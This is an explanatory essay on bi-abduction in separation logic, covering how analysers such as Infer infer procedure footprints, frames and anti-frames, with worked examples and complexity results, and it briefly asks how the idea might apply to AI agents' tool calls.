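# Bi-abduction and the automatic inference of footprints, from program analysis to AI agents

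## Footprints, separation logic and the cost of writing specifications

Bi-abduction is a form of logical inference used to work out, from a procedure's code alone, which part of a computer's memory the procedure needs and which part it leaves untouched. It comes from program analysis, the branch of computer science that builds tools to find software errors, or prove there are none, by examining code without running it. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues set out the technique in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2011), and Infer, an analyser that Facebook used on its own code, grew out of it. Program analysts use the term "footprint" for the part of the state that a procedure accesses when it runs.

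The formulas that bi-abduction works on belong to separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for programs that use pointers. A pointer is a value that holds the address of another piece of memory. When two pointers hold the same address, which programmers call aliasing, a write through one changes what the program later reads through the other. In *Separation Logic* (2002), Reynolds illustrates the problem with a short program that reverses a linked list in place. The program malfunctions if the part already reversed shares any memory with the part still to come, so a proof in ordinary logic needs an extra clause about every address reachable from both. If memory also holds a third list that the program should leave alone, the proof needs another clause to exclude sharing between that list and either of the first two. Reynolds remarks that even in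 this trivial case, this way of reasoning scales poorly.

### Describing the heap

Separation logic models a state in two parts. The store gives each variable a value. The heap is a finite partial map from addresses to values, which means that a finite number of addresses each have a cell with some content and all other addresses have no cell. Take a store in which x is 10 and y is 17, and a heap with three cells:

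10 → 42, 42 → nil, 17 → nil

This heap contains two linked lists. One starts at x and has two cells, and the other starts at y and has one. The value nil marks the end of a list.

The assertion x ↦ v is true of a heap with exactly one cell, at the address in x, with content v. So x ↦ 42 is false of the heap above, which has three cells, but true of the part that contains only cell 10. A dash in place of v, as in x ↦ –, allows any content. The assertion emp is true only of the heap with no cells, which is what remains after a program frees all three.

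The separating conjunction P * Q, read "P and separately Q", is true of a heap that splits into two disjoint parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. For example, if x is 10, then x ↦ 42 * 42 ↦ nil is true of a heap in which cell 10 holds 42 and cell 42 holds nil. No heap satisfies x ↦ 42 * x ↦ 42, because cell x cannot be in both parts. The ordinary conjunction P ∧ Q requires both formulas to hold of the whole heap, so x ↦ nil ∧ y ↦ nil can be true only if x and y are the same address.

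With these pieces we can define list(x), an acyclic linked list that starts at x and ends in nil. It holds if x is nil and the heap is empty, or if the heap satisfies x ↦ z * list(z) for some z. Cells 10 and 42 satisfy list(x) because the definition unrolls to 10 ↦ 42 * 42 ↦ nil * emp. The whole three-cell heap satisfies list(x) * list(y).

If the content of cell 17 changes from nil to 42, the two lists share their last cell. There is still a list at x, in cells 10 and 42, and one at y, in cells 17 and 42. But the heap can't be split into disjoint parts that each contain one whole list, so list(x) * list(y) becomes false. Because the formula itself rules out sharing, Reynolds's reversal example no longer needs the clauses about reachable addresses, and a third list requires only one more conjunct.

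### Triples that rule out faults

A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} specifies a piece of program C by its precondition P and postcondition Q. It usually means that if C starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. Separation logic also requires that C not cause a memory fault, which occurs when a program tries to read, write or free an unallocated address. In Reynolds's semantics, a fault aborts the run, and the triple is false if any run from a state that satisfies P aborts.

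[x] denotes the content of the cell at address x. The triple {x ↦ –} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7} is valid because the precondition supplies the one cell that the command writes to. *Separation and Information Hiding* (2009), by O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds, considers the same command with the precondition "true", which every state satisfies. No postcondition makes this triple valid, because x may hold an address that has no cell.

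A precondition therefore describes which memory a command may access as well as the values stored there. In a later survey also titled *Separation Logic*, O'Hearn (2019) explains that if C receives a piece of heap that satisfies P, it never tries to access heap outside that piece, apart from cells that it allocates itself. A valid precondition must then cover the footprint, but it may cover more. For example, {x ↦ – * y ↦ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 3} is valid, although the command never accesses the cell at y. Practitioners prefer small specifications, which mention only the footprint, and the frame rule makes it possible to rely on them.

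### The frame rule

The frame rule allows the following step:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs in R. The formula R describes the frame, the part of the current state that the operation does not need and leaves unchanged.

To see why the rule holds, suppose a heap satisfies P * R, and split it into a part h₀ that satisfies P and a part h₁ that satisfies R. By the original triple, C can run on h₀ alone without a fault. C would have faulted if it had tried to access any cell of h₁, because those cells were absent. So C doesn't access them in the larger heap either, and h₁ is unchanged. This argument relies on two properties of commands, which Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, call safety monotonicity (a command that is safe on some heap is safe on any larger one) and the frame property (the additional heap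 stays unchanged).

The same step with ordinary conjunction fails, and Reynolds gives the counterexample. From {x ↦ –} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} it would produce

{x ↦ – ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

Suppose x and y are both 10, and cell 10 contains 3. The precondition is true, but after the write the cell contains 4, so the claim that y still points to 3 is false. The separating conjunction rules out this case because x ↦ – * y ↦ 3 is false when x and y are equal.

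Calcagno and colleagues use a procedure called disposelist, which frees every cell of a linked list. Its specification is {list(x)} disposelist(x) {emp}. That triple does not mention other memory, and a reader might think it useless in a heap that also holds a list at y. Taking list(y) as the frame R gives

{list(x) * list(y)} disposelist(x) {emp * list(y)}

and emp * list(y) is the same as list(y). In the three-cell heap, the procedure frees cells 10 and 42, and cell 17 survives. In the variant where the lists share cell 42 the precondition is false and the rule offers no guarantee, which is the right result: disposelist would free cell 42 and leave the list at y pointing to an address with no cell.

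The frame rule is named after the frame problem of early artificial intelligence. A logical theory of how painting and moving affect an object also needs formulas stating that painting does not change its position and moving does not change its colour. According to *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory with M actions and N properties needs almost M times N such formulas. For programs, the frame rule removes the need for most of these statements, because one rule covers everything that a small specification leaves out.

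### One triple in place of a table

In principle, the meaning of a procedure is a function from each starting state to the set of states in which it may finish, and the alternative is to write that function out as a table with one row per starting state. Suppose a toy memory has three addresses, each of which has no cell, or a cell that contains nil or one of the three addresses. There are then 125 possible heaps, and with four possible values for x, the table for disposelist has 500 rows. With ten addresses it has about 680 billion. Analysers shrink the table by grouping concrete states into abstract ones, but Calcagno and colleagues judge even this smaller table impractical, because an analysis of linked structures has to distinguish very many abstract states.

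The single triple for disposelist replaces the table. The formula list(x) covers lists of any length at any addresses, and the frame rule covers whatever else memory may hold. The triple excludes only starting states with no complete list at x, and disposelist faults when run from those states.

O'Hearn at first tried to define a footprint as the smallest piece of state on which a program runs safely, but describing a program's behavior on those states may not be enough to specify it completely. Raza and Gardner show this with a program that allocates a new cell, stores its address in x, and frees the cell again. The program runs safely on the empty heap, so its smallest safe state is emp. But if some address l already has a cell, allocation cannot return l, so x differs from l at the end. That fact cannot be derived from the triple {emp} C {emp} with the frame rule. Raza and Gardner's formal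 definition therefore counts the one-cell heaps as footprints of this program too. Tool builders have worked with the informal notion of a footprint as the cells a procedure accesses, which is good enough for identifying the existing cells a procedure must have to avoid a fault.

### The cost of writing preconditions

Someone still has to write the small triples. Smallfoot, the first verification tool for separation logic, constructs its proofs automatically, but only after a person supplies a precondition and postcondition for each procedure and an invariant for each loop. Its successor, SpaceInvader, performed shape analysis, inferring what data structures a program builds in the heap and trying to prove that the program does not misuse them. It found loop invariants automatically and, according to O'Hearn, verified pointer safety in Linux and Windows device drivers of up to 10,000 lines.

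SpaceInvader did not infer the preconditions it needed to start an analysis. Calcagno and colleagues, some of whom built the tool, report that before running it they had to write preconditions by hand, or an artificial calling environment that served the same purpose, and that this "meant studying a program for days or weeks". This is a recollection, and they give no log of hours. They believe other shape analysers would require the same work. Their account is easy to believe given the data structures involved. O'Hearn mentions a Windows driver that handled five cyclic doubly linked lists with a common header node, three of which had further lists hanging from their elements. A precondition for such code has to describe the whole arrangement correctly. If it leaves out a cell that the code needs, the proof stops at the first access to that cell, and if it requires structures that the code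 never uses, callers that lack them cannot rely on the result.

Stronger guarantees take even more work. O'Hearn cites a proof of the message-authentication code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, that took 2,832 lines in the proof assistant Coq for 134 lines of C. For parts of a commercial operating-system kernel, 1,300 lines of C took 216,000 lines of Coq. The kernel team spent four person-years on the framework and another on the first module, though the remaining modules, some 900 lines of C, took six person-months. These proofs establish much more than the absence of memory faults, so they do not show how much work preconditions alone would take. But they indicate that hand-written specification is far from reaching the scale of ordinary software, where one company may own tens of millions of lines.

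By O'Hearn's account, Calcagno asked him in 2008 what mainly prevented SpaceInvader and similar tools from handling programs with millions of lines. O'Hearn answered that people had to supply preconditions. He proposed an analysis that would take an unannotated piece of a program and generate a precondition approximating its footprint. The analysis has to approximate because no algorithm computes the exact footprint of every program. Bi-abduction is the inference step that made such an analysis possible.

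### From procedures to AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to achieve a user's goal and carries them out through other software. Each action is a tool call, which is a request to run one named operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, with particular arguments. A plan is the sequence or program of tool calls that an agent commits to before it acts. A trace is the record of the tool calls and resource accesses that an agent or program made in one run. If a user asks an agent to delete last year's invoices, the plan might be to list a folder, delete each file whose name contains that year, and email a confirmation. The trace would show which files the agent deleted, and might also show a log file that the deletion tool wrote.

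Separation logic can accommodate the state here, which consists of files, database rows and mailboxes. A file system is itself a finite map, from paths to contents. Raza and Gardner work with a general class of models in which the heap is only one case. They require only an operation that joins separate pieces of state in any order and grouping, an empty piece, and that removing a piece leaves a single definite remainder. Whether a tool satisfies the frame property can depend on what counts as a separate piece. A tool that empties a folder satisfies it if the pieces are whole folders, but not if they are individual files, because a file added to the folder beforehand is deleted with the others.

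Footprints apply to agents too, and so does the old problem of who writes the specifications. Can a tool infer an agent's footprint from its plan or traces, as Infer does from a procedure's code? And what would that footprint miss, given that what an agent touches may differ from what its user allows it to touch?

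## How bi-abduction finds the missing and the untouched state

Abduction is the inference of a missing assumption that would make a conclusion follow. The philosopher Charles Peirce introduced it to describe how scientists arrive at explanatory hypotheses, and AI researchers later used it in diagnosis and planning. A mechanic who knows that a car with a flat battery will not start, and who sees a car that will not start, may hypothesise that its battery is flat. In logical notation, the mechanic has an assumption A (the rule about batteries) and a goal G (this car will not start), and looks for an M such that

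A ∧ M ⊢ G

where ⊢ means that the formula on its right follows from the formula on its left.

Some choices of M always satisfy the definition but are useless. M could be G itself, which would mean assuming the conclusion, or A ⇒ G, which would mean assuming that the conclusion follows from A. It could also be a contradiction, from which everything follows. Researchers therefore usually require M to be consistent with A and to consist of simple facts of certain kinds. They often also require it to be no stronger than necessary.

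Calcagno and colleagues replace the ordinary conjunction with the separating one:

A * M ⊢ G

M now describes a piece of memory that G requires and A lacks. Suppose a procedure foo(x, y) has the precondition list(x) * list(y), and an analyser reaches a call to foo having established only x ↦ nil. This state has a one-cell list at x but nothing at y, so the natural answer is M = list(y). Abduction lets the analyser assume list(y), add it to the calling procedure's precondition, and continue, where it would otherwise have to give up on the proof.

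### Two unknowns

At most calls, the current state also contains memory that the callee does not need, and the analyser has to keep track of it. Bi-abduction therefore has two unknowns:

A * ?anti-frame ⊢ G * ?frame

Here A describes the current state and G is the callee's precondition. The anti-frame is the state that the callee needs but A does not describe. The frame is the remaining state, which the callee does not touch, and it corresponds to R in the frame rule.

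Calcagno and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure q that calls foo twice:

```
q(y):
    x := a new cell containing nil
    z := a new cell containing nil
    foo(x, y)
    foo(x, z)
    return x
```

The analyser already has a specification for foo, {list(x) * list(y)} foo(x, y) {list(x)}, and nobody has written one for q. It starts from emp. After the two allocations, which the example assumes always succeed, the state is x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil. The first call then raises the question

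x ↦ nil * z ↦ nil * ?anti-frame ⊢ list(x) * list(y) * ?frame

The anti-frame is list(y) and the frame is z ↦ nil. The analyser adds list(y) to the precondition of q. It then attaches the frame to foo's postcondition, which gives list(x) * z ↦ nil as the state after the call. The second call needs list(x) * list(z). The cell at z is already a one-cell list, so nothing is missing or left over, and the anti-frame and the frame are both emp. The final state is list(x) and q returns x, so the inferred specification is {list(y)} q(y) {list(ret)}, where ret is the returned value.

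It may seem suspicious that the analyser discovers a requirement at the third line of q and then adds it at the beginning. The frame rule justifies this, by a derivation that appears in Brotherston, Gorogiannis and Kanovich (2016), in *Biabduction (and Related Problems) in Array Separation Logic*. Take two pieces of code with the triples {A′} C₁ {A} and {B} C₂ {B′}, and suppose bi-abduction finds X and Y such that A * X ⊢ B * Y. The frame rule adds X to one triple and Y to the other:

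{A′ * X} C₁ {A * X}

{B * Y} C₂ {B′ * Y}

Because A * X entails B * Y, C₁ and C₂ can run in sequence, which gives {A′ * X} C₁; C₂ {B′ * Y}. In q, C₁ is the pair of allocations and X is list(y). The allocations do not touch the list at y, so if the list is there at the start, it is still there when foo needs it.

### Symbolic heaps

In full separation logic these questions are very hard to answer automatically. Analysers therefore use symbolic heaps, a restricted kind of formula that describes a set of memory states and that an analyser can handle quickly. A symbolic heap has the form

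∃X₁ … Xₖ. (P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) ∧ (S₁ * … * Sₘ)

Each P is a pure formula, which concerns only the values of variables. In the simplest version, it is an equality or inequality between two of them. Each S is a spatial formula, which describes memory. It can be a single cell E ↦ F or a list segment ls(E, F), a chain of cells that starts at E and whose last cell contains F. If E and F are equal, the segment may be empty. The formula list(x) is short for ls(x, nil). The spatial part may also contain emp or true.

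Symbolic heaps do not allow "or", negation around a separating conjunction, or nesting of * and ∧. According to Calcagno and colleagues, researchers originally chose the form because it matched the formulas people wrote in hand proofs. The form also cannot express the separation-logic counterpart of the useless answer A ⇒ G.

The capital letters are logical variables, which do not occur in the program. A specification uses them to relate the state before a call to the state after it. For example, {x ↦ X * y ↦ Y} swap(x, y) {x ↦ Y * y ↦ X} describes a procedure that exchanges the contents of two cells. If the cell at x contains 3 when swap is called, the analyser has to work out that X is 3 before it can use this specification. Finding such values is part of the abduction problem.

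### The search for the anti-frame

The algorithm that Calcagno and colleagues built for large programs shrinks the question. It cancels the parts of the known state and the goal that match, and puts the rest of the goal into M. At each stage it applies the first row of this table that fits.

| Situation | Step |
|---|---|
| The goal has no memory left except true, or it is emp and the known heap is also empty | Stop, and put any remaining pure facts of the goal into M |
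| Part of the goal holds in the empty heap, such as ls(z, z) | Delete that part |
| The known state has E ↦ F and the goal has E ↦ F′ | Cancel both cells and assume F = F′ |
| The goal has a segment from E, and the known state has a cell or segment from E to F | Cancel the known piece and let the required segment start at F |
| The goal has a cell at E, and the known state has a segment from E to F | Assume that the segment is not empty, split off its first cell and cancel it |
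| The goal has a cell or segment that matches nothing in the known state | Move it into M, unless it contradicts the known state |

If no row fits, the algorithm fails. Some steps call an ordinary theorem prover for symbolic heaps. If that prover is sound, every M the algorithm finds satisfies A * M ⊢ G.

Consider a state in which the cell at x contains y, and a goal that requires a cell at x followed by a list from wherever that cell points. Writing 0 for nil, as C programmers do, the question is

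x ↦ y * [?] ⊢ x ↦ X * ls(X, 0) * true

Both sides have a cell at x. The algorithm cancels the two cells and assumes that their contents are equal, y = X. The question becomes

(y = X ∧ emp) * [?] ⊢ ls(X, 0) * true

The known heap is now empty, so no known cell can supply the start of ls(X, 0). The segment might be empty, but only if X is 0, and nothing establishes that. So the algorithm moves ls(X, 0) into M, and what remains is

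(y = X ∧ emp) * [?] ⊢ true

which needs no further memory. Putting the assumptions together gives M = (y = X ∧ ls(X, 0)). The missing memory is a list that starts at y.

A simpler method would be to give the original entailment to an existing theorem prover, let the proof fail, and declare that whatever the prover could not establish is missing. Calcagno and colleagues point out that this goes wrong here. An ordinary prover doesn't look for a value of X, so it cannot match x ↦ y with x ↦ X, and it reports all of x ↦ X * ls(X, 0) as missing. Adding that to the known state gives

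x ↦ y * x ↦ X * ls(X, 0)

which requires two disjoint cells at the same address. No heap satisfies it. The goal does follow from it, but only because everything follows from a contradiction, and a procedure with this precondition could never be called.

### From the anti-frame to the frame

The full bi-abduction procedure first runs the search with G * true as the goal, which produces M. It then uses the theorem prover to check whether A * M is contradictory, and fails if it is. Finally, it subtracts G from A * M, and the remaining memory is the frame.

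For the first call in q, the search starts from

x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0 * [?] ⊢ ls(x, 0) * ls(y, 0) * true

The known cell x ↦ 0 supplies the start of ls(x, 0). The rest of that segment is ls(0, 0), which holds in the empty heap, so the algorithm deletes it. No known cell starts at y, so ls(y, 0) goes into M. The cell at z is left over, and true covers it. Without true in the goal, the algorithm would get stuck here because nothing in the goal would match that cell. The combined state x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0 * ls(y, 0) is consistent, and subtracting ls(x, 0) * ls(y, 0) from it leaves the frame, z ↦ 0.

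The consistency check matters when the state and the goal give different contents for the same cell. Given the state x ↦ 2 and the goal x ↦ 3, the search cancels the cells and returns 2 = 3, which the check turns into a failure. Every other solution would also be contradictory, since no additional memory can change what the cell at x contains. Some impossible goals fail before this check. If x is 0 in the state and the goal is x ↦ –, the algorithm cannot move the cell into M, because no cell can have the address 0.

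The order of the rows in the table affects the quality of the answer. Suppose the known state is x ↦ z and the goal is ls(x, z) * true. Cancelling the cell leaves ls(z, z), which the algorithm deletes, so nothing is missing. If the algorithm moved unmatched segments into M before deleting empty ones, it would answer ls(z, z), which also allows a cycle of cells through z that the callee doesn't need.

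### Better and best solutions

Most abduction questions have several solutions, and Calcagno and colleagues define when one is better than another. Size comes first. M is spatially no larger than M′ if

M′ ⊢ M * true

which means that every heap satisfying M′ contains a part satisfying M. If this holds in one direction only, the smaller solution is better. If it holds in both directions, the logically stronger solution is better.

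By this standard, list(y) is better than list(y) * z ↦ nil because the extra cell serves no purpose. A contradiction is the worst solution. Strength decides between emp and "emp or x ↦ nil". Neither is spatially smaller than the other, and emp is stronger, so emp is better. The frame rule already extends a triple with precondition emp to heaps that contain a cell at x, and it also guarantees that the cell stays unchanged. The stronger precondition is therefore preferable here, even though one that admits more states is usually more useful.

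Bi-abduction compares solutions by their anti-frames first, and by their frames only when the anti-frames are equally good. If the known state is x ↦ nil and the goal is list(x) * list(y), the best pair has list(y) as the anti-frame and emp as the frame. Adding z ↦ nil to both gives another valid pair, which is worse because its anti-frame is larger. Keeping the anti-frame list(y) but weakening the frame to true is also worse, because true gives no information about the leftover memory.

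Calcagno and colleagues prove that every abduction question has exactly one best solution. The proof uses the separating implication A −* G, which is true of a heap if adding any disjoint heap that satisfies A produces a heap that satisfies G. Every solution M entails A −* G, almost by definition. Now keep only the minimal heaps that satisfy A −* G, so that a heap drops out if some smaller part of it would do. Those heaps form the best solution. As a formula it is

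(A −* G) ∧ ¬((A −* G) * ¬emp)

This formula is of little use to an analyser. It restates the question without identifying any missing cells, so it doesn't show a programmer what memory a procedure requires. At the time of the paper, no automatic prover for separation logic could handle formulas of this form, but an analyser needs at least to recognise contradictory formulas quickly so that it can discard them and keep its search manageable.

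The best solution is emp exactly when G follows from A. Computing best solutions is therefore at least as hard as deciding entailment, which is undecidable for symbolic heaps with arbitrary recursively defined data structures.

An exact algorithm exists for a much smaller language, in which symbolic heaps contain individual cells but no list segments. For each required cell, it considers every known cell that might be the same one, and the possibility that the cell is missing. It also finds the heaps that could never coexist with the known state, since the formal definition of a solution admits them, and then removes everything that is not minimal. The answer can be a disjunction of many symbolic heaps. With ten known cells and five required ones, there are 63,591 ways to match some, all or none of the required cells, before any simplification.

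Lists create a further problem for this method. The formula x ≠ 0 ∧ ls(x, 0) guarantees a cell at x, so if the goal is ∃X. x ↦ X * true, nothing is missing. The exact algorithm removes the quantifier first and then looks for a solution that works for a given X. The only solution is a contradiction, because ls(x, 0) does not determine what the first cell contains.

### The case where two pointers are equal

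The fast algorithm avoids this growth by ignoring most aliasing. Consider

x ↦ 3 * [?] ⊢ y ↦ 3 * true

Suppose the known state is x ↦ 3 and the required state is y ↦ 3. The fast algorithm answers that y ↦ 3 is missing. But if x and y hold the same address, the known cell is the required cell and nothing is missing. The exact algorithm finds both possibilities and answers "x = y and emp, or y ↦ 3". The fast algorithm considers x = y only if the known state already establishes it.

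Calcagno and colleagues defend the shortcut mainly for performance. Comparing every required address with every known one would produce large disjunctions, which slow an analysis badly as they accumulate. They also had no efficient way to compute the best solution with lists, so examining aliases would not have made the algorithm exact. Finally, they argue that the aliased case seems to be needed only rarely in proofs, whether by hand or by machine. They give no count to support this, though they had considerable experience with such proofs.

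Some inferred preconditions exclude safe calls. Take a procedure that reads the cells at x and y and returns the sum of their contents. It is safe to call when x and y are equal, but the analyser infers the precondition x ↦ X * y ↦ Y, which is false in that case. A caller that passes the same pointer twice therefore cannot use the specification, and the analyser may fail to prove anything about that caller. The specification is still true, because it covers only states that satisfy its precondition. For a procedure that frees both cells, excluding the aliased call is correct, because freeing the same cell twice is a memory fault.

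If the program tests whether two pointers are equal, the analyser still considers both outcomes, because it analyses the branches of a conditional separately. One of the paper's small test programs walks around a circular list and stops when it returns to its starting point. Although the abduction step ignores aliases, the analyser correctly inferred that the procedure needs a circular list, because it got the missing equality from the loop's exit condition.

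The algorithm can also fail to find a solution when one exists. If the goal in the example above is y ↦ 3 without true, no row of the table fits, so the algorithm fails even though "x = y and emp" is a solution. The analyser always includes true, so this particular failure does not arise in practice. Calcagno and colleagues mention more complicated questions, pointed out by Nikos Gorogiannis, where the algorithm fails even with true in the goal.

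### How hard bi-abduction is

The fast abduction algorithm typically runs in less than cubic time in the size of the formulas, and its worst case is cubic, assuming each call to the underlying theorem prover takes time linear in the size of its input. The cubic bound does not establish how hard abduction itself is, because an incomplete algorithm can be fast on a hard problem. *The complexity of abduction for separated heap abstractions* (Gorogiannis, Kanovich and O'Hearn, 2011) studies that question for symbolic heaps.

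Brotherston and colleagues studied programs that use arrays. Their logic replaces list segments with a formula array(a, b), which is true of a heap consisting of every cell from address a to address b, whatever the cells contain. It also allows arithmetic on addresses. In one example, a procedure inserts a message m of k bytes at the start of a buffer b of n bytes, where k is less than n. It first shifts the old contents right by k bytes, then copies the message into the space this leaves.

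After the shift, the analyser's state contains two blocks, the first k bytes of the buffer and the remaining n − k. The copy needs the first k bytes of the buffer and the k bytes of the message, so the anti-frame is the message and the frame is the rest of the buffer. Joining the two parts of the buffer gives a precondition for the whole procedure, in which the message and the buffer occupy separate blocks of memory.

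In the general case, the algorithm chooses an order, consistent with the arithmetic in the formulas, for all the addresses at which a block begins or ends. It then compares the intervals that the goal and the known state cover. The anti-frame includes every stretch of addresses that only the goal covers, and the frame includes every stretch that only the known state covers. Brotherston and colleagues prove that a solution exists exactly when a suitable order exists.

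The chosen order becomes part of the inferred precondition, which can make it narrower than necessary. For the message and the buffer, one order gives a precondition that places the whole message before the buffer, and another gives one that places it after. A person would combine them and require only that the two be separate. As with aliases, fixing how pieces of memory relate makes the search easier but the specification less general.

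Without quantifiers, this problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows of such an algorithm. The hardness proof encodes a packing puzzle called 3-partition. Given 3m numbers that add up to mB, each between a quarter and half of B, the puzzle is to divide them into m groups of three that each add up to B. For example, if B is 10, the numbers 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 divide into two groups of 3, 3 and 4. In the encoding, the known state contains single cells with gaps of B addresses between them, and the goal requires arrays whose lengths are the given numbers. The arrays fit into the gaps exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

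Even deciding whether an array formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so some of the difficulty comes from arrays and arithmetic rather than from abduction. For symbolic heaps with list segments, deciding satisfiability takes only polynomial time.

As far as anyone knows, ordinary entailment between array formulas is harder to decide than bi-abduction. Brotherston and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class Π₂ᵖ, which consists of problems of the form "for every choice of these values, is there a suitable choice of those?" Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems lie outside NP. The result is surprising because a solution to a bi-abduction question must itself satisfy an entailment. However, an algorithm that decides entailment must account for every possible arrangement of memory, while one for bi-abduction can pick a single arrangement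 and write it into the anti-frame, so that the entailment has to hold only for that arrangement.

Calcagno and colleagues had remarked that abduction is at least as hard as entailment. The array result does not contradict this if the aim is to find the best solution, because a best solution shows whether anything was missing. Finding some consistent solution is easier, and one is often enough for an analyser, provided that the resulting precondition is not so narrow that callers fail to meet it.

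Bi-abduction for arrays can lose the advantage when the goal contains existentially quantified variables. If their use is unrestricted, the problem is also at least as hard as every problem in Π₂ᵖ. Deciding whether a solution exists is no harder than without quantifiers, however, if no quantified variable stands for the content of a cell.

### Other data structures

The search can also handle data structures other than singly linked lists. To add one, a tool builder supplies axioms about how its pieces combine and split, such as that a segment from x to y and a separate segment from y to z together form a segment from x to z. Calcagno and colleagues show how to turn each such axiom into a step of the search, and they used a version with doubly linked and nested lists in their experiments.

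These formulas describe the shape of a structure but not the order of its values. Curry and Le (2020), in *Bi-Abduction for Shapes with Ordered Data*, extend bi-abduction to sorted lists and binary search trees. In one example, the code inserts a node y into a sorted list. It first reads the value stored in y, so the anti-frame is a node at y. It then calls a procedure that requires a sorted list and finds the right position in it. At that call, the sorted list is the anti-frame and the node at y is the frame. The inferred precondition is a sorted list and a separate node to insert. Several earlier methods inferred the shape first and the ordering afterwards, so a poor shape limited the ordering they could find. Curry and Le infer both in one stage. They prove that their procedure is sound and always terminates. They tested a prototype on benchmarks from SL-COMP, a competition for separation-logic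 solvers, but these results give little indication of how it would perform on a large program.

All of these methods require someone to define the data structures in advance. Second-order bi-abduction, which Le developed with other colleagues, infers these definitions along with the anti-frame and the frame. It can handle shapes beyond lists and binary trees, but it covers only shape, not the ordering of values.

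## From a procedure's code to its summary

A bi-abduction question concerns a single operation. To get a specification for a whole procedure, the analyser executes the code symbolically, running it on formulas instead of actual memory. It keeps two symbolic heaps, one for the precondition found so far and one for the current state. Both start empty.

At each operation, the analyser updates both heaps as it did at the calls in the earlier procedure q: the anti-frame goes into the precondition, and the frame joins the operation's postcondition to form the new current state. Calcagno and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that frees two cells:

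```
free_both(x, y):
    free(x)
    free(y)
```

The analyser comes with a specification for free, {x ↦ –} free(x) {emp}, and proceeds as follows.

| Point in the code | Precondition so far | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | emp | emp |
| After free(x) | x ↦ – | emp |
| After free(y) | x ↦ – * y ↦ – | emp |

On an empty heap, free(x) would fault. The analyser abduces x ↦ – and continues as if that cell had been there from the start. It does the same at free(y), and the result is {x ↦ – * y ↦ –} free_both(x, y) {emp}.

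The analysis could instead restart from the top of the procedure whenever it finds something missing, but if a long stretch of code came before free(x), it would have to analyse that stretch twice. The frame rule makes the second pass unnecessary, though Calcagno and colleagues concede that restarting sometimes works better when the earlier code has branches.

For a sequence of operations with no branches or loops, this method provably finds exactly the smallest heaps on which the sequence runs safely, provided that every abduction step returns the best solution and each operation's precondition picks out at most one part of any heap. The fast abduction algorithm does not always return the best solution, so in practice the inferred precondition only approximates the footprint.

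### Expressing requirements at the start

A precondition describes the state in which a procedure starts, but the analyser often finds a missing cell after the code has changed some variables. The analyser therefore uses a logical variable for each parameter's initial value, such as X for x, and tries to state every requirement in terms of these logical variables.

Sometimes no precondition can guarantee the missing fact. Suppose a procedure sets y to f(x) and then calls g(y). The specification of g requires a non-zero argument, but the specification of f doesn't constrain what f returns. Abduction finds that y ≠ 0 is missing, but no condition on x at the start guarantees it, so the analysis of the procedure fails. This can happen even if f always returns a non-zero number. If f involves hashing or cryptography, for example, the analyser may be unable to work out its result and has to treat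 it as arbitrary.

Conditionals need special treatment too. The analyser adds the condition on each path to that path's precondition. For a procedure that writes to the cell at x only if x is not 0, this gives two preconditions, x ↦ – and x = 0 ∧ emp. An ordinary analysis would assume x ≠ 0 on one path and x = 0 on the other, without adding either condition to the precondition. That would leave x ↦ – as the only usable precondition, which excludes the safe call with x = 0. The analyser falls back on this ordinary treatment if it can't express the condition in terms of the initial values.

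For the same reason, when the code calls a procedure, the analyser tries every specification of that procedure. An ordinary analysis can stop at the first one that fits, but here each specification may lead to a different precondition for the caller.

### Callees before callers

The analyser works from the bottom of the call graph upwards. It starts with procedures that call only built-in operations, infers their specifications, and stores them. Each procedure's stored set of precondition and postcondition pairs is its summary. When the analyser reaches a call, it uses the callee's summary instead of analysing the callee's code again. If several procedures call one another recursively, it analyses them as a group.

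Because no procedure's analysis depends on its callers, the analyser can work on a library or an unfinished program that has no main procedure. Calcagno and colleagues add that it can analyse independent groups of procedures on separate processor cores, and that after a programmer edits one procedure, the stored results for procedures that don't depend on it remain valid.

This order also limits the damage when a program uses a data structure that the analyser's formulas can't describe. A bottom-up analysis may fail on one procedure and still produce good specifications for others, whereas an analysis that follows the whole program from its main procedure may carry the resulting imprecision into everything it analyses afterwards.

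### Loops and lists of unknown length

Symbolic execution would never finish on many loops without some form of generalisation. This procedure frees a linked list:

```
free_list(x):
    while x ≠ 0:
        t := x
        x := [x]
        free(t)
```

In the first iteration, the analyser finds that it needs a cell at X, the initial value of x, and calls that cell's content X′. In the second it needs a cell at X′, and in the third a cell at the address stored there. The candidate precondition grows by one cell per iteration:

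X ↦ X′

X ↦ X′ * X′ ↦ X″

X ↦ X′ * X′ ↦ X″ * X″ ↦ X‴

To stop this, the analyser applies abstraction, which replaces a formula with a more general one. After the second iteration it replaces the two cells with the list segment ls(X, X″), which may have any length. The third iteration adds the cell X″ ↦ X‴, and abstraction merges it into the segment, giving ls(X, X‴). This formula differs from the previous one only in the name of its endpoint, so the analyser stops iterating. The loop ends when x is 0, so the endpoint must be 0, and the candidate precondition is ls(X, 0), or list(x).

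Abstraction merges two links of a chain only if nothing else in the formula refers to the address between them. If another variable held that address, the merged formula would no longer show that the variable points to an allocated cell.

An analyser can safely abstract the current state, because every heap that satisfied the old formula also satisfies the new one. But abstracting a precondition admits starting states that the analyser has never tried, and the code may fault on some of them. After finding that free_list needs a chain of two or three cells in its first iterations, the analyser guesses that a chain of any length will do. Calcagno and colleagues defend the guess on the grounds that a program that works on lists of two or three cells rarely fails on lists of four or five.

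They also give a program for which the guess is wrong:

```
needs_even_list(x):
    while x ≠ 0:
        x := [x]
        x := [x]
```

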